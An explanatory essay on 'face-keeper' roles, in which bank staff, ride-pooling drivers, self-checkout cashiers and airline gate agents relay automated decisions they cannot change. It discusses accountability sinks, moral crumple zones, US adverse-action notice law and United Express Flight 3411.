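# People who front automated decisions they do not make, and who answers for those decisions

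## What a face-keeper role is

Banks, airlines, insurers, online platforms and public agencies now decide many cases with software or fixed rules that leave no room for judgement. They still employ people to tell customers the result. Often those employees took no part in the decision and cannot change it, yet customers ask them to explain it and, if the news is bad, to find a way round it.

The arrangement is older than artificial intelligence. A driver registering a car at a motor vehicle office shows proof of insurance on a phone. The clerk says the office needs a paper card. When the driver protests, the clerk replies that there are no exceptions and that clerks have no authority to override the rules. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019), a law-review article on automated decisions, uses an encounter like this as an example. Three questions help to analyze it.

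- Who decides? The agency, when it wrote its paperwork requirements. Nothing remained open by the time the driver reached the counter.
- Who speaks to the customer? The clerk.
- Who can change the outcome? Not the clerk. Connecticut did later relax its requirement and accept digital cards, but that was a change of rule for everybody, and it came too late for anyone whom the office had already sent home.

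If a credit-scoring model replaces the paperwork rule, the three answers stay much the same. But the clerk could at least name the missing paper, while an employee who relays a model's output may not know the reason for it.

A face-keeper role is a job in which a person presents an automated decision to those it affects without having made it. The person has no decision authority, which is the power to settle the outcome in a particular case, and little or no override power, which is the power to change an automated outcome after the system has produced it. The customer may still have recourse elsewhere, meaning any route by which an affected person can get a decision explained, reviewed, corrected or compensated. For example, a clerk who has no power over a decision but can pass the file to a supervisor who does still holds a face-keeper role, and the customer may be well served.

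"Face-keeper" is not an established term in law or research, and it has no known author. Researchers describe much the same position under other names. In *Frontstage Mediation Work*, a study of drivers for a shared-ride service, Sohn, Kwak and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for the work of anticipating and managing mismatches between automated decisions and what users expect. "Frontstage" comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to theatre. In this case, passengers see the driver but not the logic of the decision. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026), an interview study of workplace AI, calls a worker in this position an "explainer-of-record".

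Sohn and colleagues add that friction with customers arises even when the system works exactly as its designers intended. More accurate software would therefore not necessarily eliminate the role. Their term refers to a kind of work, whereas "face-keeper role" refers to a position. A clerk who dismisses a customer's complaint and calls the next number holds the position but does very little of the work. They present the term as part of a preliminary vocabulary drawn from a single service.

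### Roles that resemble it

Several other jobs also place a person close to an automated decision. The three questions separate them.

| Role | Who decides | Who speaks to the customer | Who can change the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-keeper | Software or a fixed rule | The face-keeper | Someone else, or no one |
| Professional who takes software as advice | The professional | Usually the professional | The professional |
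| Reviewer who rubber-stamps | The reviewer on paper, software in practice | Sometimes the reviewer, often nobody | The reviewer, on paper |
| Hidden worker | The worker, wholly or in part | Nobody; the customer sees only an interface | The worker, within the firm's instructions |

A doctor who reads a scan with the help of detection software may also have to deliver a result that a machine helped to produce, but the doctor can look again and reach a different view. Lee and colleagues interviewed six physicians who used such tools, and one radiologist told them, "We make the final call". A recruiting director in the same study, however, said that the team usually went along with the system's recommendation, and that anyone who disagreed had to explain why to colleagues. The recommendation was still formally advice, but when people have to justify only their disagreements with the software,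 decision authority can shift to it without any change in the job description.

A reviewer who rubber-stamps decisions is a more extreme case. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, calls a process quasi-automation when it includes people only as a basic rubber-stamping mechanism in an otherwise completely automated system. For example, border police receive computer-generated suspicions about airline passengers. An officer may in theory ignore a suspicion, but Wagner thinks this highly unlikely, based partly on conversations with people who know the practice. He also cites a figure from Frontex, the European Union's border agency, that a guard has 12 seconds on average to judge whether a traveller is legitimate. He has firmer numbers for self-driving cars, where drivers need around 10 seconds to regain basic control from an automated system and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate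 control, which is too long for most emergencies. He argues that the driver is there largely to reassure the public and to be held legally liable.

Quasi-automation matters legally because some protections apply only to purely automated decisions. Adding a human signature may take a decision outside those protections, and Wagner calls the result a regulatory grey area. European data protection authorities tried to narrow it in 2018 with guidance, quoted by Brennan-Marquez and colleagues, that oversight must be more than a "token gesture" and that the person doing it must have the authority and competence to change the decision. It is harder to tell from outside whether a particular signature meets that standard.

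The concept leaves out contact with the customer. A rubber-stamping reviewer works before the decision is final and may never meet anyone affected by it. A face-keeper deals with those people all day, after the decision has been made. One person can do both jobs, such as a border officer who accepts a computer's flag on a traveller and then has to stop that traveller in person.

Hidden workers do part of the deciding out of sight in services that appear automated, which makes them nearly the opposite of face-keepers, who work in plain sight at the counter and decide nothing. In 2017 it emerged that Expensify, an app that advertised automatic scanning of receipts, was paying people through an online labour market to transcribe some of them by hand. Delivery robots on the Berkeley campus looked self-directed, but workers in Colombia were sending them directions every five to ten seconds. Brennan-Marquez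 and colleagues discuss both as "faux automation".

### Apparent and actual human involvement

That contrast comes from a simple model in *Strange Loops*. Debate about automated decisions usually focuses on whether there is a "human in the loop". Brennan-Marquez and colleagues take this to mean that a machine first sorts the cases, but a person has some meaningful influence over particular ones, which can include overriding the machine. They also ask whether a person *appears* to have that influence, so the two yes-or-no questions give four combinations.

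"Strange Loops" classifies decisions by whether a person appears to be involved and whether one is. In manifest humanity, a person appears to be involved and is, as when a doctor uses imaging to reach a diagnosis. In full automation, nobody appears to be involved and nobody is. In faux automation, people do the work but are hidden. In skeuomorphic humanity, a person seems to have influence but has none. A skeuomorph is a design feature kept from an older technology as an ornament, like the shutter click on a phone camera that has no shutter. The category includes chatbots that pass for people and real people whom the organisation has left without discretion, such as the motor vehicle clerk, who is an ornamental part of the interface.

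The paper describes two harms. The first is to the individual. Customers who see a human being may think that a good argument, or an emotional one, could work, and so spend effort on an appeal that nobody present can grant. The paper regards this as a bait-and-switch that calms people without offering them real recourse, and that can leave them feeling alienated and slighted. The second harm is to collective governance, meaning the public's ability to decide how far automation should go. Suppose officials appear to run a benefits office, but software settles every claim. Citizens might be content with that, in which case the office should admit it. They might want an official with real discretion, in which case somebody has to pay for one and decide when in the process the official steps in. Or they might prefer automated decisions with a human manner. Citizens won't debate these options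 if they believe that officials already make the decisions.

A person who cannot change a decision may still be the right person to deliver bad news. The article mentions a Californian family who were angry in 2019 after a doctor gave a patient a terminal prognosis over a robot's video screen. They objected to how the news was delivered, not to how the prognosis was reached.

The first harm also depends on what customers believe. Many people at a counter know that the clerk cannot bend the rules, so they are not deceived, but they still have nobody to argue with. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues concede that their two-by-two scheme oversimplifies such differences, since people may see that someone is involved but misjudge how much that person can do. They base their argument on examples rather than measurements of what customers think. The argument also concerns perception and contestability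 more than blame, for which two other concepts are more useful.

### The accountability sink

In his book *The Unaccountability Machine*, Dan Davies uses the term accountability sink for an arrangement that stops the complaints of affected people from reaching those who set the policy. Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, a reading note on the book, quotes him as saying that a sink "has to break a link" to function, meaning that what the affected person says must have no effect on how the system operates. In the note's example, a hotel company executive cuts the cleaning staff to improve the accounts, and a guest arrives to find that their room isn't ready. The clerk can offer a voucher but can't say when there will be a room, and the guest has no way to tell the executive what the cuts have done.

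Some accountability sinks have no one fronting the decision. 250bpm's essay *Accountability Sinks*, which quotes Davies at length, describes a credit company whose plastic cards had space for 24 characters. Employees warned the people in charge that some applicants had longer names, but the business team decided that there were too few of them to justify a new card design. The company rejected these applicants without telling them why, so the applicants could not learn that there was something to complain about. Accountability sinks therefore include silent rejections as well as face-keeper roles.

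The essay also claims that formal process is fundamentally a technique for avoiding responsibility, but its own examples do not fully support this. Pilots' checklists are formal processes that save lives. Another example is a 1991 runway collision at Los Angeles that killed 35 people. The controller had cleared a jet to land on an occupied runway, and she told her supervisor so. Nobody punished her, and the investigation turned to working conditions in the tower, including faulty radar. 250bpm counts this as a case where limiting accountability did good. By Davies's condition, it is the opposite of an accountability sink, because the information reached people who could fix the problems in the tower. A sink is defined by lost feedback, and leniency towards the person nearest the error can help to preserve that feedback.

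A Working Library also reports what Davies calls the fundamental law of accountability: people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. This is often wrong as a description of what happens to people at work, though it is attractive as a standard of fairness. The next concept deals with the cases where it fails.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the image to people who work with automated systems. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had limited control. The blame falls on the nearest operator, which protects the technology's reputation instead of the person.

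Elish, who studied accidents and their press coverage, begins with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so operators had to infer it from an auxiliary tank. Because that tank stayed full throughout, they shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water, which made the meltdown worse. Managers had also left a recurring filter problem unfixed for weeks. Within two weeks of the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* attributed it mainly to human error in a front-page headline. Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the automation handed control to pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring it, and they failed to recover from a stall. American coverage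 focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but had not yet done so on that aircraft.

The operators and pilots made serious mistakes, which Elish does not deny, but she argues that they were blamed out of proportion to their control. She distinguishes this from ordinary scapegoating because the structure of the system helps to produce it. Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly so long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover itself goes wrong, the autopilot still counts as working correctly under the certification, which leaves only the pilot to blame.

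The human operator does not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of knowing that anything was wrong, apart from patients' reports of pain. By the time the story became public, months of inquiry had already found the manufacturer at fault. Elish infers that moral crumple zones tend to form quickly after a well-publicised event.

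This limits how far the idea applies to a service counter. A refused refund doesn't make the news, and a face-keeper, unlike a pilot, usually had no controls to mishandle. Elish also writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and doesn't address legal liability. Popular writing has extended the idea to jobs that exist to take blame. The jmason.ie blog post *The new position of "sin eater"* (2025) relays Ethan Mollick's name for a future worker who supplies the legal culpability that an AI cannot. Willison (2026) quotes Kyle Kingsbury's blunter term, "meat shields", for people accountable for machine-learning systems they supervise. Both predict such work but give no evidence of how common it is.

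### Where the blame goes, and the accountability gap

The people who set the policy escape blame in both an accountability sink and a moral crumple zone, but the two differ in whether anyone else takes it. In an accountability sink nobody does. Davies's bumped airline passenger cannot fairly fault the gate attendant and finds nobody else to fault. In a moral crumple zone the wrong person takes the blame. An observer could tell them apart by following a complaint to see whether it disappears, as in a sink, or ends in a bad rating, a reprimand or a lawsuit against the employee who happened to be nearest, as in a crumple zone.

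An arrangement in which no one is responsible can turn into one in which frontline staff are blamed. Davies describes how 440 ground squirrels arrived in Amsterdam on a KLM flight in April 1999 without import papers. Staff could not send them on or return them, and shredded them on the orders of a Dutch government department. Until then the case had been a matter of procedure, with no one in particular responsible. Afterwards KLM's management called the order unethical and said that its employees had acted "formally correctly" but had made an "assessment mistake". Davies objects, in a passage that 250bpm reproduces, that nobody can realistically follow orders 99 per cent of the time and then act independently on the hundredth. One episode cannot establish a pattern, but this one fits Elish's view that crumple zones form after the event.

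An accountability gap exists when whoever must answer for a decision cannot change it, and whoever could change it does not have to answer. To answer for a decision here means to justify it, explain it, or absorb its consequences, which is close to how Lee and colleagues define accountability. The hotel clerk answers by explaining, and the pilots of Flight 447 answered by absorbing the blame, so the term covers cases with and without blame. Both parts of the definition are required. If an employee cannot change a refusal, but a manager who can override it takes the customer's call the same afternoon, the employee is in a face-keeper role without an accountability gap. The Therac-25 lawsuits closed a gap by making the manufacturer answer for a machine that the technicians could not have fixed.

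## Bank staff and ride-pooling drivers who answer for a system

Five of the 16 people Lee and colleagues interviewed worked in finance, where underwriting software approved or denied loans and staff told applicants the result. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one banker said. She had to explain a decision she had not made and help the customer work out what to do next.

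All 16 worked in the United States, six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management. The researchers chose these fields because the software had a different place in each one's chain of decisions. Everyone had used their system for at least three months. The interviews lasted about an hour and a half and took place at work, where each person showed what they entered, what the system returned and what they did about it. The researchers counted rule-based programs as AI alongside machine learning, so their findings don't depend on the software being especially advanced.

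### Assistant, arbiter and manager

Lee and colleagues sorted the systems into three roles, according to who made the important decision and who had to justify it.

| Role of the AI | Workers in the study | Who decides | What workers needed an explanation for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Six physicians | The physician | Checking the software's suggestion against their own judgement |
| Arbiter | Five finance staff | The software | Telling the customer what happened and what to try next |
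| Manager | Two crew members at a chain, a supply chain analyst, a recruiting director and a marketing manager | The software, unless someone justifies a departure from it | Seeing and challenging how it treats people over time |

The user of a software assistant can ignore its suggestions. One radiologist wanted the software to warn him when features of a scan, such as the thickness of the image slices, might limit how well it could detect a bleed. He could use such a warning because he still made the diagnosis.

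A manager sets out what staff are expected to do. One crew member said that somebody came in once a week to check that staff were following the scheduling system. Another had noticed that the same colleague was always assigned to the bar, and wondered whether the system favoured faster workers. Explaining a single shift would not have answered his question, which was about the pattern across shifts. People in these jobs answered mostly to bosses and colleagues.

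Only the arbiter role produces face-keepers. A worker in this role is the person designated to explain an institution's automated decision to whoever it affects, and to answer for it.

The researchers use the term accountability-authority asymmetry for cases like the banker's, where workers stay accountable for outcomes after some or all of the authority over those outcomes has moved to an AI system. A banker relaying a denial is accountable for it but has no authority over it, whereas a physician using an AI assistant has both. The term covers only the worker's half of an accountability gap. The other half is whether the people who could change the decisions had to answer for them. The study has no direct evidence on that, because Lee and colleagues did not interview the executives who adopted the software, its designers or any customers.

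### Denials without reasons

One of the finance workers, a banker who also managed a branch, said the software could do what staff used to do, much faster and in larger quantities, but left them "in the dark" about things they needed to know to help customers. People who assess an application themselves learn the reasons for the result as they work. Once the software did the assessing, staff had no other way to learn those reasons.

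A loan officer saw educating clients as part of his job, but he didn't always understand why the system gave answers such as "no" or "refer with caution". In one case, a customer had referred a friend in a very similar situation. The software approved one and denied the other, and the officer could say little more than "Uh, I don't know man, I'm sorry."

The software may still have been consistent. Two applicants who look alike to a loan officer may have different credit files, and the difference may justify treating them differently. But the officer couldn't find out, so he could neither defend the denial nor report it as a mistake, and he would have given the same apology whether it was right or wrong.

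Staff also knew things that the software did not take into account. Two participants described customers who had gone bankrupt after medical-insurance events or natural disasters. In their professional judgement, the system's decision did not fully reflect these customers' circumstances, presumably because a bankruptcy that follows a flood is poor evidence of how somebody handles money. The system gave them only limited ways to register an exception, add the missing context or change the recommendation. Both participants were branch managers, so customers at their branches who asked to speak to the manager would have reached somebody with the same limited options.

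First of all, the finance staff wanted an explanation they could repeat to customers in person. In a design exercise after the interviews, they drafted explanations addressed to the customer, whereas designers of AI explanations often assume that the worker is the audience.

They also wanted to know what would change the result. "Which levers do I need to pull?" one banker asked. Researchers call the answer to such a question a counterfactual explanation. An applicant might learn, for example, that the software would have approved the same loan if their monthly debt payments had been $200 lower.

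They also needed a way to register exceptions like the medical bankruptcies. Lee and colleagues call this contextual override or case repair. Meeting this need would go further than meeting the other two. Better explanations leave the decision unchanged, and so does a note on the file unless somebody with authority reads it. A real override would give the branch back some authority to decide, but staff might use it for customers they like.

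Five interviews can show that the position exists and what it is like, but not how common it is. Role and industry also overlap almost completely in the sample, with all the arbiters in finance and all the assistants in healthcare. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the bankers' needs came from the software's role or from banking, and recommend studying arbiter systems outside underwriting. Sohn and colleagues' study of South Korean drivers offers a partial comparison.

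### Pooled rides in South Korea

Hyundai Motor Group launched the ride service Shucle in Sejong and Paju in 2021 and has since expanded it across South Korea. One vehicle carries several passengers who booked separately. Software decides who shares the vehicle, which route it takes, the order of its stops and when it should arrive, and updates the route as requests come in. The operator employs the drivers, who carry out these decisions.

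Sohn and colleagues interviewed 16 drivers, five in Sejong and 11 in Paju, for 40 to 60 minutes each. The interviews took place 18 to 22 months after the launch, when drivers had had time to form habits around the system. The drivers were 58 years old on average and had been in the job for about 15 months. The researchers had conducted the interviews for a broader study of algorithmic management, and analysed them again to see how drivers dealt with passengers' reactions to the software's decisions.

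Those reactions come from pooling itself. A detour to collect a third passenger may be the best choice for the group and still make the first passenger late. Nothing has malfunctioned, so the driver can't promise a fix. Sohn and colleagues did not check particular routes against the software's records, but any system that optimises for a group will sometimes disappoint one of its members.

They divide the drivers' frontstage mediation work into four practices.

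Drivers **anticipated** how passengers would react to a wait, a detour or an unfavourable drop-off order, and expected long delays to cause more complaints than small changes of route. One driver described starting to watch the passenger in the rear-view mirror when a detour appeared on the screen. Neither the passenger nor the operator could see this work, because at this stage the drivers had not yet said or done anything.

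When an arrival time slipped and a passenger started huffing, another driver absorbed the frustration by apologising "like I'm the one who's late". The driver's reason was that passengers would otherwise delete the app and never come back. Drivers also adjusted their tone and manner throughout the ride to keep the atmosphere calm.

**Translating.** Passengers ask why the vehicle has changed course. Drivers had limited training in the system's logic and limited access to it, so they improvised explanations from what they could see and what they remembered from earlier rides. One said that the route had changed because another passenger had joined, which is something a driver can observe. Another told passengers that "this is set as the most efficient route overall", a claim about the software's calculations that the driver had no obvious way to check. But staying silent was risky too, because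 passengers who got no convincing answer could start to distrust the driver.

**Recalibrating** means keeping the system's decision but changing how to carry it out, such as by taking a shortcut or letting someone out near the designated stop. One driver said of accumulated delays, "I just start speeding to make up for the lost time." The system's log may show that the driver left the route but not why, which makes the driver look disobedient. Speeding also endangers people who had no part in the original complaint.

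The software decides and the driver speaks to the customer, much as in the bank. The answer to the third question differs because a driver can change the outcome a little, unofficially and at some personal risk, by letting someone out near the stop. A banker has no equivalent. Drivers also had more information for explaining a decision, since they could see the new passenger climb in. The loan officer with the two friends could see only a "yes" and a "no", so he apologized to the frustrated customer but had nothing with which to explain the decision.

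Passengers can rate each ride, and the ratings contribute to the driver's evaluation. A passenger may therefore mark a driver down for a detour the software chose, which would be a small-scale moral crumple zone. The ratings also give drivers a direct reason to calm passengers down, whoever caused the problem. Sohn and colleagues do not report how often a routing decision led to a bad rating, or whether anyone lost pay or work as a result.

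When a driver succeeds, the operator has a record of the route and perhaps a decent rating, but no record that the passenger was furious until the driver apologised. The operator therefore loses information about where the software's decisions disappoint people, as in Davies's accountability sink, though here the driver's skill contributes to the loss. The researchers warn against addressing this by turning the driver's work with passengers into another metric or form of surveillance. They would prefer services to reconsider how much explanation, discretion and accountability they leave to drivers.

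The researchers heard only from drivers, not passengers. They found some participants through on-site managers, which could have made them more guarded, though one still admitted to speeding.

### Blaming the machine

Supermarket cashiers who supervise self-checkout have another way out. They can side with the customer against the machine. *Pseudo-Automation* (Moradi, Levy and Cheyre, 2024) draws on interviews with 22 current and former cashiers in 15 US states. The title refers to technology that hands a task to unpaid customers without really automating it. A cashier who used to scan one person's shopping at a time now watches several machines and steps in when something goes wrong. Often a machine has stopped because it detected what may be an unscanned item in the bag. The cashier then has to deal with a possible theft while still providing friendly service.

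Some cashiers dealt with this by blaming the technology, which the researchers call scapegoating. One would come to the machine and say, "Well, you know how computers are." Staff at a health-food store would run after people they saw leaving without paying and say that their card hadn't gone through. A dollar-store cashier told customers that everything was automated and that he was only "like a help book or a manual", and they usually replied, "Stupid computers."

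Others used "hyperservicing", disguising surveillance as help. An employee at a home-improvement store described asking suspected thieves what they were building with all their tools, until some abandoned their carts and left. Hyperservicing required the cashier to decide who looked suspicious, whereas scapegoating usually began with an alert from the machine.

These cashiers had more power than the bankers. Self-checkout systems often pause until an employee approves a sale or removes an item, so the employee can frequently resolve the problem on the spot. The dollar-store cashier was playing down his own part. He presented himself as a face-keeper because it was safer than appearing to accuse somebody, and several interviewees had good reason to worry about abuse. Daniel Schneider, quoted by Harvard Kennedy School, says that customer bullying and disrespect are more common in stores with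 self-checkout. The machines may not be the cause, since stores that install them may differ in other ways.

Blaming the machine works for cashiers because everyone has seen self-checkout make mistakes. In Siegel Family Endowment's interview *The Human in the Loop*, Pegah Moradi points out that this excuse becomes harder to use if a system clearly catches someone stealing. More accurate software could therefore make the cashier's job more confrontational, although Moradi and colleagues also say that fewer false alarms could reduce confrontations. Both are predictions, because their interviews covered existing machines.

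This excuse helps a banker less. The customer cannot see whether the underwriting software has made a mistake, and still needs to know what to do next. Moradi gives the example of a doctor who tells a patient that the rules are fixed and the system won't allow anything else. She thinks this frustrates the patient and reflects badly on the whole hospital. Finding out whether customers in general react differently to a machine's decision would require experiments, not just these interviews.

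Moradi argues that organisations should leave frontline staff some discretion, but she also describes a difficulty. A referee may be relieved to say that Hawk-Eye, the ball-tracking system used in tennis and football, made the call. If the referee overrules it, people may be angry at him or her for not trusting the technology. Being able to overrule a system can therefore expose staff to blame, particularly when the public believes that the machine is usually right.

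### Cooling

Sohn and colleagues describe the drivers' handling of disappointed passengers as a form of "cooling the mark out", a confidence-trick term that Erving Goffman analysed in a 1952 essay. After the victim, or mark, has lost his money, one of the swindlers stays behind to help him accept the loss so that he doesn't call the police. Goffman used this as a model for how people adapt to failure.

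In a 2026 article, Moradi, Karen Levy and Elizabeth Chiarello applied the idea to frontline enforcement work that involves technology. All three had studied such work before, and they summarise two of the earlier projects. Levy studied roadside inspections of truckers' electronic logging devices. Drivers and officers, who had been adversaries, could unite against an unfamiliar device that neither fully understood. Chiarello studied pharmacists whom drug policy had turned into gatekeepers for controlled substances. Some avoided choosing between treating a patient and policing one by saying the drug was out of stock.

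The pharmacist's excuse and the cashier's joke both prevent a quarrel, but the excuse can leave the customer worse off. A shopper whose alert turns out to be false can pay and leave. A patient who hears that a drug is out of stock doesn't learn that anyone has refused it, and so can't challenge the refusal. An apology for a loan denial falls somewhere between the two, because the applicant knows about the refusal but may think that nothing can be done.

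Cooling can help applicants when a denial is sound and final, because the banker helps them accept it and plan around it. It harms applicants who had a good case and a way to take it to someone who could hear it. A banker who can't see the reasons for a denial can't tell which kind of applicant they are dealing with.

### What US lenders must tell a refused applicant

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act makes the lender itself responsible for explaining a refusal, so the task isn't left entirely to the person at the desk. Lenders generally have 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of their decision. If they refuse credit, they must provide an adverse-action notice that either gives the reasons in writing or tells the applicant of the right to request them.

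Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the specific, principal reasons for a denial. Saying that the applicant failed to meet the lender's internal standards or reach a qualifying score is not enough. A bare "no" from underwriting software would not meet the requirement either.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds duties when a lender relies on a credit report. The lender must identify the agency that supplied the report and disclose any credit score it used, along with the main factors that lowered the score. The applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. The lender must also state that the agency didn't make the decision and can't explain the reasons for it, so the applicant's questions go back to the lender.

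Neither Act exempts lenders that use complicated models. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said in a 2022 circular that a lender must give specific reasons even if its algorithm is too complex or opaque to understand. In a 2023 circular it added that lenders can't tick the closest reason on the government's sample form if that reason is not the real one. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so anyone relying on these two should first check their status. The duty to give specific reasons is statutory and doesn't depend on the circulars.

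Lee and colleagues do not report what notices the bankers' customers received or whether the bankers saw them, but the legal requirements can still be compared with what the staff lacked.

A notice should give at least part of the explanation they wanted to pass on. If the lender has to identify the principal reasons, it can also show them to the loan officer. He could then have explained the decision, at least in part, to the friend whose application failed, even if he couldn't discuss the other customer's file. The notice may still arrive weeks too late to help in that conversation. A lender could fix this without any change in the law by giving staff the reasons as soon as the software returns a decision.

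The notice does much less to answer the question about levers. The official commentary on Regulation B says that a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence", for instance, without saying that the period was too short. An applicant who reads that their income was insufficient for the amount requested can guess the direction of the necessary change, but not its size. (In the European Union, disputes over how much a person may learn about a credit score have reached the courts as data-protection cases.)

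A notice also doesn't give staff a way to register exceptions. For the customers whose bankruptcies followed a medical event or a disaster, the notice could accurately list "bankruptcy" as the reason, as the sample form does. Disputing the credit report wouldn't help these customers either, because the report would be correct.

Another part of Regulation B comes closer to what the branch managers wanted. When a lender considers an applicant's credit history, the applicant can ask it to also consider information showing that the history doesn't accurately reflect their creditworthiness, and the lender must do so. It doesn't have to approve the loan, but a person or a system has to take the information into account. To use this rule, a customer would need to know to ask, and the branch manager would need a way to pass the information on.

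## Airline gate agents and an airline chatbot

Dan Davies illustrates the accountability sink with a bumped airline passenger who has only a gate attendant to argue with. Most such arguments end at the gate, but one that began in Chicago in April 2017 ended up before Congress, and the inquiries into it show in some detail what the staff on the spot could and couldn't decide.

In a second case, from Canada, the customer dealt with a chatbot instead of a person, and the dispute was about whether the airline had to honor what its chatbot had said.

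### United Express Flight 3411

Flight 3411, which Republic Airline operated under United's brand, was due to leave Chicago O'Hare for Louisville at 5:40 p.m. on Sunday 9 April. *United Shares Comprehensive Timeline of UA3411* (Klint, 2017), a travel blog post, reproduces United's own account of the evening. United had sold one ticket too many for the 70-seat aircraft. Nobody volunteered to take a later flight, so United bumped a passenger who had no seat assignment yet, and the others boarded.

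Then four crew members needed seats because their own flight to Louisville had a maintenance problem. They were due to work on a flight from Louisville to Newark early the next morning, and without them United expected to cancel at least one flight and disrupt the plans of more than 100 customers. The pilots' union ALPA (2017) said that Republic had assigned them to Flight 3411 within minutes of its scheduled departure. The aircraft was full, so the gate staff needed to empty four seats.

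An agent offered the seated passengers $800 in travel credit plus meals and a hotel room. No one accepted, so the agent turned to United's procedure for choosing whom to remove. At a House hearing three weeks later, United's chief executive, Oscar Munoz, called it an "automatic system" that relied mainly on how much passengers had paid and their status in United's loyalty programme (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *Oversight of U.S. Airline Customer Service*, 2017). United had told senators that the deciding factors were fare class and domestic itineraries, according to *Read United Airlines CEO's Full Response to Lawmakers* (Toh, 2017).

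This rule was simple, but it left staff with little to say to passengers who had to leave because other people's tickets cost more. Southwest told the same hearing that it bumped whoever had checked in last, which is easier to tell a passenger. A gate agent can explain it in one sentence, and the passenger can see how to avoid being bumped next time.

The supervisor first spoke to a couple, who left and received compensation. The supervisor then spoke to David Dao, a 69-year-old doctor, and his wife, but Dao refused to leave. After apologising and failing to persuade him, the supervisor got off to consult United's zone controller, who said the next step was to contact the authorities. The supervisor went back and told Dao this. Security officers from the Chicago Department of Aviation then came aboard and couldn't persuade him either. While the supervisor was off the aircraft again, trying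 to call a manager, the officers dragged Dao out of his seat. He ran back on board, and they removed him a second time. Toh reports that, according to Dao's lawyer, Dao lost two front teeth, broke his nose and suffered a concussion.

United's rule determined who had to leave, and the supervisor had to tell them. It is less clear who could have changed the outcome. The supervisor left the aircraft twice to consult someone else, which suggests that nobody on board could.

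### What the staff could offer

During the standoff one passenger did offer to leave, for $1,000. United's account says that it needed two volunteers to spare the Daos, and that nobody else would go without a guarantee of reaching Louisville that night. Klint adds, from United's letter to the Senate, that a later United Express flight to Louisville was full. United also couldn't promise that the earlier flight with the maintenance problem would leave. (It did, several hours late, with one of the bumped passengers on board.)

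Scott Kirby, then United's president, said in his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation* (2017) that employees had lacked the authority to offer enough compensation or alternative travel. So money may not have been the only obstacle. A car to Louisville or a seat on another airline might have won over people who had turned down $800. The size of the offer is also uncertain, because the published account gives $800 but Klint notes that United's letter to the Senate put it at $1,000.

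United had a financial reason to keep the offers low. View from the Wing's *United Unveiled Its Response to the Passenger Dragging Incident* points out that federal rules capped the compensation an airline owed a bumped passenger at $1,350, so paying a volunteer more would have looked like a waste.

Munoz said in his *Testimony before the House Transportation & Infrastructure Committee* (2017) that the most important failure was that employees "did not have the authority to do what was right". He qualified this at the hearing, saying that once staff had to remove somebody who was already seated, "no rules, no empowerment, no training can deal with that". He thought the airline had to avoid creating the situation, for instance by booking its crews earlier. The two statements are compatible, because an agent with more money to offer might have freed the seats, and an earlier crew booking would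 have moved the problem to the gate, before anyone had sat down.

In a letter closing its investigation, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2017) found that United had used non-discriminatory criteria to select passengers, but had committed two violations by initially paying one passenger too little and by not giving the Daos the required written notice of their rights. The Department could not establish whether United had offered to let one of the Daos stay after another passenger volunteered, because the witnesses' statements conflicted. It took no enforcement action and did not review the conduct of the security officers.

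The letter doesn't cover how much authority the staff had, because the rules the Department was enforcing didn't require them to have any. An airline could comply fully and still send an employee to deliver a decision that nobody nearby could change.

Munoz's answers also suggest why United hadn't dealt with the problem sooner. A congressman asked whether United had ever called the police to remove somebody because of overbooking. Munoz first replied that it had happened on "a good amount of occasions" and "without incident", though when pressed he spoke only of safety and security. According to United, the Chicago officers had usually got customers to comply. If passengers leave quietly when an officer appears, headquarters has no reason to question the policy. This time other passengers filmed what happened, and the video spread widely and reached the people who set the policy.

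### Changes in gate authority

By the time of the hearing on 2 May, four airlines had changed their policies or were about to.

| Airline | What staff could offer | Passengers already on board | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United | Up to $10,000 for volunteers; help from a new team in finding other routes | No removal except for safety or security | Crews booked at least 60 minutes before departure; less overbooking |
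| American | No upper limit; a hotline from the gate to a support desk | No removal to make room for another passenger | More staff seeking volunteers before passengers reach the airport |
| Southwest | Discretion in general terms | Intention never to bump them | No overbooking in ordinary sales from 8 May |
| Alaska | Explicit discretion for agents over compensation | Intention to avoid bumping them | A review of overbooking |

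United also promised an app that would let gate agents and flight attendants compensate customers on the spot with miles or credit for future flights. Alaska's staff already had something similar on their mobile devices. View from the Wing adds that Delta, which did not send a witness to the hearing, also gave its staff more discretion over compensation.

A high compensation limit doesn't necessarily mean that the gate agent can approve the money. Munoz's testimony gives United's limit but not how much of it an agent can offer without asking anyone. American's agents have to call the support desk. They would still be fronting decisions they don't make, but the passenger would be much better off, because someone with the power to override the decision would be on the phone before the dispute escalated. On Flight 3411, the supervisor was still trying to reach a manager when the officers acted.

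View from the Wing doubted that United would stop calling the police. United's promise to stop has an exception for safety and security, and its review let staff decide when police help was necessary. An employee who can offer a passenger $10,000 has less need to call an officer, but a tired employee might still call one if that seems quicker.

### Whether the larger offers reduced bumping

William McGee of Consumers Union told the House hearing that US airlines had bumped 40,629 passengers against their will in 2016. Nearly 700 million people flew that year, so the rate was about 0.6 per 10,000 passengers. United reported 3,765 cases among 86.8 million passengers, or 0.43 per 10,000, and Alaska reported 0.4. View from the Wing notes that United's total excludes its United Express partners. Such a figure would therefore not have counted the people bumped from Flight 3411.

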